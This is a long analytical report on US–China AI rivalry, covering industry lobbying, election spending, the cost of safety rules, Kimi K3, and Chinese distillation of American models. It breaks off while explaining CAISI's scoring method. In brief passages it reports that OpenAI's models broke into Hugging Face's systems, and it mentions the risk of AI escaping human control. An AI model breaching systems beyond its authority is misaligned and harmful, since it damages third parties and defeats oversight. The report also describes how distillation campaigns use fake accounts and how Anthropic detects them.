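President Trump answered the September essay with a series of posts about the importance of winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd, sided with the president. David Sacks later described Huang's fall as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. These critics say Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI and would give away an American advantage to reduce them.

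Amodei answers that pacing AI development doesn't mean halting it, and that tighter chip controls would slow China at the same time. This is reasonable if the controls work as well as he hopes. If chips still reach China, an American slowdown would shrink the US lead, and his critics would have a point even if they are wrong about the dangers.

Beijing objected to the same essay for the opposite reason. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source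 models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that describing AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilization turns an AI company from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure".

Liu's remark comes closest to the accusation about public money, because governments pay for strategic infrastructure and rescue it when it fails. It would apply equally to OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir. The Global Times has its own reasons for printing such views. In its May paper, Anthropic had already suggested that the Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile were probably trying to influence American policy. That is a fair warning about their motives, but it doesn't refute Xiao, who was right about the competition.

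Anthropic has a reply to Xiang. It says that it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and that such talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. That position is consistent, but China would have to accept the result. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should threaten to throttle China's trade to obtain one that binds both sides. This suggests that controls might be most useful as something to bargain with, which is hard to do while refusing to relax them.

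Some American critics think that Amodei hasn't shown why the lead matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. That is a serious problem for Amodei's essay, in which he also warns of AI escaping human control. Amodei could answer that a lead gives America time to solve the problem, but then the case for export controls depends on America using that time well.

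### What the companies' interests can show

Anyone who knew only how the two companies make their money could have guessed which side each would take. Huang's claim that chip sales help America and Amodei's claim that they harm it are therefore poor evidence of which is true, and officials should instead judge the reasons each man gives. This supports the wider accusation that companies use China to argue for policies they would profit from. It does little to support the narrower accusation that they do so to win government money, since Nvidia offered the government a share of its sales and Anthropic wanted rules and enforcement much more than money.

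Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about whether chip sales to China strengthen or weaken the American position. Unless the sales make no difference, one of the companies is giving Washington roughly the right advice while profiting from it. Rejecting every argument that benefits the company making it would therefore rule out the correct one too.

The companies' interests did not necessarily produce their beliefs. When Amodei objected in 2017 to the idea of selling AGI to China, he had no company of his own and no Chinese competitors to hold back. He may well have built a business without Chinese customers because of what he already believed about the Chinese government. The same case is harder to make for Huang, because Nvidia was selling chips in China long before anyone had to justify those sales as good for America.

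## Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the campaign against AI regulation

Mark Zuckerberg was answering a question about regulation, not asking for money, when he warned the Senate about Chinese competition on 10 April 2018. He was testifying because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legislation might prevent another such case. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, Zuckerberg replied that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

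He was largely right about face recognition. SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, had just raised $600 million and become the world's most valuable AI start-up. Its rival Megvii had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a contest at a computer-vision conference in 2017. VentureBeat, which reported both facts, found his assessment reasonable. But these companies owed much of their success to a government that used face recognition for public surveillance, and Facebook could not have matched that advantage even without consent rules. Facebook also had a product at stake, a home device with face recognition that it had reportedly delayed because of privacy concerns.

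In his notes for the hearing, Zuckerberg extended the argument to antitrust, where it was weaker because China blocked Facebook and few Chinese internet companies had expanded much abroad. Facebook had also reportedly been developing censorship software in the hope of entering China, so Zuckerberg had recently seen the country as a market. He raised China again at a congressional hearing in July 2020, more starkly than any of the other technology executives, according to Fortune (2020). His case was stronger by then because the Chinese-owned app TikTok was competing with Facebook for American users.

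### The American Edge Project and SB 1047

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also paid others to make the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with 24 member organizations, received only one donation in its first accounting period, for $4 million. Facebook had acknowledged contributing to the group, so Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* concluded that the company was its only funder. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's later total at more than $85 million.

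When the group turned to AI, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook advertisements in about five months. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 of them. In them, the group repeatedly claimed that regulating AI would harm small businesses and that China would overtake the United States in AI. In some, it called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group was plainly using the claim about China to seek regulatory relief, though the advertisements cost a tiny fraction of the $85 million, and it had been campaigning against other technology laws for years.

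Arguments about China mattered less in the largest state campaign of the period. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the model down. Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Responsible Statecraft says that opponents widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and that national security arguments worked better in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

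Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers in Washington who favoured regulation changed their position to "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brought up China. He may be overestimating his influence, but he evidently thinks the national security argument is effective. He could also believe it, since people with several sincere arguments naturally repeat the one that works best.

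*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found participants dismissing other ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the race to China. OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal pre-emption two months earlier, and Google wanted it to override state laws on frontier models. The Republican-controlled Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

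President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that passed them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. By May 2026 the White House had told OpenAI that it could pursue regulation at the state level anyway, people familiar with the matter told Semafor.

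### The delayed order of May 2026

Trump was due to sign a different executive order on 21 May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how useful AI could be to hackers. Under the order, developers could have voluntarily submitted their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to endanger that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

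David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called the president that day. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk called too. Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay, PYMNTS reported. Sacks reportedly objected that the reviews would become a licensing system in practice and that a future president could make them compulsory. Both are reasonable worries about American politics, and a company could have them even if China had no AI industry. Trump publicly gave China as his reason, which suggests that he found it the most persuasive reason or the easiest to defend.

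The victory lasted less than two weeks. In early June, Trump signed a revised order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to review their models, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Opponents had cut the review period by two-thirds, and the order was still voluntary and gave the government no power to block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). A later draft order, for an industry body that would regulate its own members, also stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). By September, Congress had stalled too, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress's inaction suited companies that wanted no federal duties, but it left state laws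 in place.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

By then the industry was trying to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it in August 2025 with $100 million. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. The network wants one federal law to replace state rules. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), it argues that regulation helps China and protects established companies from new competitors.

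NOTUS reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Meta set up its own committees and put $45 million into one and $20 million into another, which then stayed inactive, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's policy chief Brian Rice said its new group would back state candidates who "defend American tech leadership at home and abroad" (*Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*).

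Anthropic paid for much of the opposing campaign. It gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a network that favours stronger safeguards, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. By Gage's count, groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

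The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

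In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it spent money on. It had put $4.8 million into the largest, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the winning Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters elsewhere rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Scott Wiener, whose safety bill the industry had defeated in California, won a seat in the House with Public First's support. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that most of the races AI and cryptocurrency companies spent money on were for safe seats, so their victories are little evidence of the power of their money.

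The defeats are also an imperfect test of the argument about China. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of AI money is hard to separate from that swing. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost too. Still, the argument had worked better in a phone call to the president than in the Senate in 2025, and an industry with over $100 million could not win votes with it.

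### What safety rules would cost

The case against regulation has three steps:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers have no such rules.
3. American rules will therefore hand China the lead.

Scott Alexander estimated the size of the first effect in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He mainly considered New York's RAISE Act, a California law called SB 53 and a federal bill drafted by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Under these proposals, the largest developers would publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

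Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training a coming model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for likely later requirements, such as outside audits.

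America started with about ten times China's compute. If training costs 2 per cent more, the same budget pays for a slightly smaller model, and the advantage falls to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. The table uses that estimate to convert higher costs into lost time.

| Increase in training costs | Remaining compute advantage | Lead lost |
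|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Alexander sympathizes with the safety movement, and his figures are rough guesses. But even if they were off by a factor of five, rules would shorten the US lead by about a month at most. They would have to double the cost of training to threaten most of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks claimed in June 2026.

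Sacks opposes safety rules because of China, yet he has worked to loosen controls on chip exports. Alexander cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the chip sales under discussion would cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, a far larger loss than any in the table. Sacks's positions are consistent only if he accepts Nvidia's argument that chip sales keep China dependent.

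### China's own rules

The second step, as companies usually put it, is wrong. In July 2023, China adopted rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The rules require developers to file their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Trump's order of June 2026, by contrast, is voluntary.

However, these rules mainly govern what a chatbot may tell the public, and a Chinese company could obey them without checking whether its model helps hackers. Beijing also softened them to help its industry, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy that were in the draft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that such leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. A company could therefore fairly say that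 China's rules target different dangers and that Beijing adjusts them with competition in mind.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the third step. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief makes sense only if a lead won by deregulation lasts, if rules seriously slow innovation, and if racing without safeguards makes the country more secure. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

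On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If rivals catch up so fast, a country gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. But his opponents can use the same evidence, because a country with a short lead has less room for delay. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, but much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental standards, and AI may be different.

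His third point is the strongest. Criminals can use an unsafe American model against American hospitals, and Chinese spies can steal one that its developer has guarded badly. Rules on testing and security could prevent some of this harm, but having the fastest developers would not. The title describes how both countries become more exposed, whoever is ahead, when their governments deregulate out of fear of each other.

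Abiri thinks the belief persists partly because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight, but he accepts that national security concerns also contribute to it. Anthropic shows how commercial and security concerns can mix. It supports binding safety rules, but in 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

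### Fifty laws and slow approvals

Industry's best answer is that regulation could do more harm through delay than through the cost of testing. The table covers training costs, but a government could also delay the release of a finished model. A 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of a lead of six to nine months, while the 2 per cent cost increase would use up less than a week of it. The order Trump postponed was voluntary, so companies could have avoided the wait, but Sacks feared that it would not stay voluntary for long.

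Even a compulsory wait would do less harm than this suggests. A developer could train its next model while officials examined the last one, so each release would come three months late, but the delay would not grow from one release to the next. The wait would most hurt businesses and government agencies that needed the new model immediately.

Alexander himself thinks that some state laws could do real damage, and gives Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as an example. It requires institutions that make decisions with AI, such as schools and hospitals, to assess their systems every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A developer spending billions would hardly notice these requirements, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. China hopes to do best at applying AI, so fifty state versions of this law could hurt America in the area where its position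 is weakest.

This is a good argument for a single national law, which could still include safety duties. If fifty states required the same test, a developer could run it once and send each state the results, which would cost little more than complying in one state. Costs multiply when states make conflicting demands. Ball's bill would have overridden state laws while keeping most of the safety duties in the California and New York proposals. A company worried only about conflicting state rules should be content with a similar bill.

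### Regulatory relief compared with public money

By Alexander's figures, the safety duties would cost a developer roughly $250 million to $1.5 billion, or one to two per cent of a training run costing $25 billion to $75 billion. Avoiding them would be worth more than the $200 million ceiling of the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but much less than the tax credit OpenAI sought, which could have reached $175 billion across Stargate. OpenAI therefore potentially had more to gain from public money than from avoiding the safety duties, although relief from copyright claims might have been worth as much as the public money.

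Meta's interests are different. It had revenue of about $164 billion in 2024, almost all from advertising, and pays for its data centres largely from its own profits. A privacy law that reduced its revenue by 1 per cent would cost it more than $1.6 billion a year, and a break-up could cost far more. Andreessen Horowitz has reasons to want both lighter regulation and government spending, because it invests in many young AI companies that would struggle with complicated state laws and in defence companies such as Anduril that depend on government contracts.

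Regulatory relief is also easier to obtain than a tax credit, which needs an act of Congress and adds to the deficit. Sacks and his allies needed only a few telephone calls to delay an executive order. The companies and their investors have therefore put more money into seeking such relief. OpenAI asked for tax credits in a letter to the White House, but its president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $75 million to an election campaign to get lighter regulation, and Meta set aside another $65 million.

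## The 2026 alarm over Kimi K3 and the copying of American models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in early tests. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was the largest open-weight model so far. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei and many others had not expected a Chinese company to get this close for another six months. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Moonshot let anyone download the weights from 27 July.

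Share prices fell the day after the launch. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, lost 7 per cent, although it had just reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9 per cent and Nvidia 1.2 per cent. Chip shares had already been falling, so K3 explains only part of these losses. The steepest drop Gordon reports was in Hong Kong, where Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, lost almost 30 per cent. Fear of price competition would explain that fall, but a belief that China was beating America would not.

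The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 had been stronger. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Senator Chuck Schumer used the same comparison to argue that Congress should invest in AI. Stargate's backers announced their $500 billion plan the day after R1 came out, before the panic, and the money was private, though The Diplomat treats the plan as a sign that this sort of talk was winning money. Many of the calls in 2025 were for more spending, whereas the argument in 2026 was mostly about what to restrict.

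### What the companies told Washington

Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models. Ball, a policy analyst who had drafted a federal AI bill, had joined OpenAI that month. According to The Wall Street Journal, he also pointed out that developers raise billions to pay for computing power, and that nobody could finance better models if most people used free ones. That worry is about revenue and would apply equally to free models from France. Ball later said that he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI, and OpenAI said he was not speaking for the company.

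Accounts differ on whether the companies privately sought a ban. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading laboratories "or their allies" proposed banning open-source models. The source didn't name the laboratories, and an ally's proposal may not have reflected a laboratory's position. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic said they only wanted a level playing field.

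In public, both companies opposed a ban. Anthropic published a statement by Amodei on 27 July in which he called such bans protectionist and made three requests:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Deter Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from.

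OpenAI's requests changed during the year. In June, Sam Altman urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject compulsory approval of new models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September, OpenAI wanted compulsory national rules, including evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). K3 had appeared in the meantime, but OpenAI's own models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. That incident might have changed OpenAI's position even without Chinese competition.

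None of these requests would have sent public money to OpenAI or Anthropic. The clearest request for public investment came from companies defending open models. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and more than 260 other organisations, but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. They also asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tools. The letter invokes American leadership but never mentions China.

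### How cheap models take customers

The table shows what three developers charged for output in July 2026. They price it by the token, which is a word fragment. The last column shows what a company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay each month.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $15,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $870 |

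K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put its price closer to those of Anthropic's mid-priced models than to Moonshot's earlier discounted prices. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that 98 per cent of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. His argument fits DeepSeek better than K3, because by these prices Fable cost only about three times as much as K3.

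Open weights also limit what any seller can charge. Another company can download K3, run it on its own computers and sell access, paying for chips and electricity but not for Moonshot's research. Anthropic's prices have to cover its research as well as its computing. Moonshot therefore has to compete with other companies selling its own model, which may be another reason investors sold shares in Chinese developers.

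American companies were already using these models. Gordon writes that DoorDash, the food delivery company, was moving simpler work to Kimi, and that Cursor, an American coding tool, had built an agent on an earlier Kimi model. In the week of K3's launch, Chinese companies made the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between suppliers. This overstates their share of the market, because OpenRouter doesn't count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so cheap models had not stopped it from growing.

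The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China see the low prices as a deliberate strategy. In a joint report of November 2026, they argue that state funds and subsidised computing let Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while customers come to depend on their models. They compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. They also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running that version even if its developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. Dependence is more likely to come from needing a newer model, which a customer could buy from another developer.

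### How distillation works and how companies detect it

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The training adjusts the developer's model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce similar answers. The stronger model can also write out its reasoning step by step or grade the weaker model's attempts. Distillation is cheap because the developer pays for finished answers and avoids much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model.

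Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, and some learn from competitors' open models. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to refine its Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Anthropic complains about competitors that use false accounts to get round its ban on Chinese customers and break its terms of use.

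A single request rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that share payment methods, send requests at the same times, or concentrate on one narrow skill. Resellers make copying harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

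Identifying the company behind the accounts takes other evidence. Anthropic says details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax, another Chinese developer, while MiniMax was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### The accusations and who can check them

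Anthropic has published or given senators the following figures for four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). If all the accounts were active throughout those 45 days, each sent an average of about 26 requests a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic would have had trouble detecting the campaign by checking accounts individually.

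Anthropic made the accusation against Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, warning that copying would help China reach the abilities of its Mythos Preview model. Two days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable models, fearing that military intelligence in China and elsewhere might use them. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for a time. There is no evidence that the letter caused the restrictions, but a company that tells officials its products could strengthen China risks prompting them to restrict those products.

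On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot had had time to use them, since Fable had come out only in June. But developers usually distil during a short part of training, as an engineer told MarketWatch, so Moonshot might have added Fable's answers late. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

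In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". With that phrase, the agencies stopped short of accusing Beijing of ordering the copying.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic holds the records of who used Claude, and it says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. The agencies' agreement is some evidence, because they don't profit from Anthropic's sales and may have their own intelligence. But they work for an administration that had already accused China of industrial-scale theft in April. Usage records also show only what Claude sent out. Moonshot's training records would show whether those answers made K3 better, but Moonshot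 has little reason to publish them.

Chinese responses have mostly been about American motives. Officials and state media called the allegations against Moonshot part of an effort to contain China, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026). Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times said the talk of a ban reflected American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). They may be right about the anxiety, but Moonshot could still have copied Claude. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and as of late July Moonshot had not publicly addressed the claim about its chips, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

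### Is copying the main reason for China's progress?

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on distillation. Florian Brand, the engineer who spoke to MarketWatch, thinks the concern is largely overblown.

Anthropic's figures give Brand some support. If copying were the main cause of progress, the companies that copied most should have the best models. But MiniMax made almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, the company that alarmed Washington. DeepSeek's total was about 1 per cent of MiniMax's. This is only a rough test, because the figures cover only the copying Anthropic detected of its own models, and some exchanges are far more useful than others.

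The quantity of text is also small. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens taken from American models would be less than a thousandth of the total. But a developer can use a small number of excellent answers late in training to teach a model to reason or write software, and these may improve the model much more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

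Chinese developers have other advantages. Gordon mentions cheap electricity, thin profit margins and engineers who have learned to use scarce chips efficiently. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model of 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. These advantages explain low prices better than high quality, although a company with limited computing power can also build better models by using it efficiently. Copying is probably one important cause among several, but the public evidence can't show how much it contributed.

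Anthropic has an interest in attributing much of China's AI progress to copying. It wrote in February that much of this rapid progress came from American models, and that people were wrong to take it as proof that export controls had failed. Investors could also draw the wrong conclusion from China's progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026) asked in Fortune whether Anthropic could defend its lead if rivals could extract Claude's abilities through ordinary-looking conversations. Blaming copying makes Anthropic's research look valuable, but it also shows how easily others can obtain the results.

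### Copying and overtaking

Warning that Chinese companies are copying American models is different from warning that those companies are about to overtake American ones. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, needs Claude to exist first, and copying alone helps it little with problems that no American model can solve. Amodei made the same distinction when he wrote that distillation could bring China "within a few months of the US frontier" but could not give it equal or superior abilities.

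People outside the two companies made the bolder claims in this episode. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks" and titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The case that Moonshot could soon overtake Anthropic is weaker if much of K3's quality came from Fable.

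Still, a close follower can pass a leader who stops. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind and every American developer pauses for a year. The company might catch up in three months by copying, but would then have nothing better to copy for the remaining nine. If its own research moved at a third of the usual American pace, it would end the year three months ahead. Many people in the industry were thinking about slowing down. On 28 July an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026).

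This argument works only if the follower can make real progress alone. A company that depended heavily on copying would slow down once American models stopped improving, so people who attribute most of China's progress to copying should worry less about a pause. They should also want American developers to keep their best models private during testing, since nobody can distil a model without access to it.

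### The charge of protectionism

Conservatives made some of the sharpest attacks on the alarm. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House from outside, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, accepted that the Chinese challenge was real, but his Washington Examiner article *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) urged Republicans not to let the companies "turn patriotic language into a protection racket".

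Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suspected that safety rules would let one or two companies capture the market. Yet he used China's progress as an argument as much as the companies did. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (Swanson, 2026), he argued that China "has nearly caught up" and that America should therefore regulate AI lightly. His claim about Chinese progress is stronger than Anthropic's, and he used it to support the opposite policy.

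Many of the critics had money at stake too. Start-ups benefit from cheap models, and The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* reports that a group of 179 start-ups asked the administration not to ban foreign open models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. She suspects that OpenAI opposed a ban partly because it didn't want officials deciding which models companies could offer.

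Amodei answered that a ban would protect American developers without making anyone safer, because criminals would ignore it and a Chinese military model might never be public. OpenAI likewise told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Both companies had publicly rejected the policy that would have helped them most directly, which is evidence against the crudest version of the charge that they warn about China for their own gain.

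Their other requests could still protect them. Action against distillation would make it more expensive to compete with Claude and GPT. Compulsory safety tests could be hardest for open models to pass, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If K3 failed such a test, the effect on American customers could be much the same as a ban. Amodei would exempt less capable models, and he says testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used one from Z.ai in responding to the attack by OpenAI's models.

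In November, the House committees proposed another remedy under the heading "Build the American Alternative", because they found that no American open-weight model could match the Chinese ones on both price and performance. If Congress pays for such a model, it could be funding a cheap competitor to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

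## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead in AI at six to nine months. A month later, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk put it at "a matter of weeks". K3 accounts for some of that difference, but people who measure the same model at about the same time can also differ this much, because they use different tests and convert the scores into months in different ways.

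### From test scores to months

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that the model trailed the leading American models by about eight months.

CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from the marking of examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance p that a model solves a task is then

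p = σ(θ − δ)

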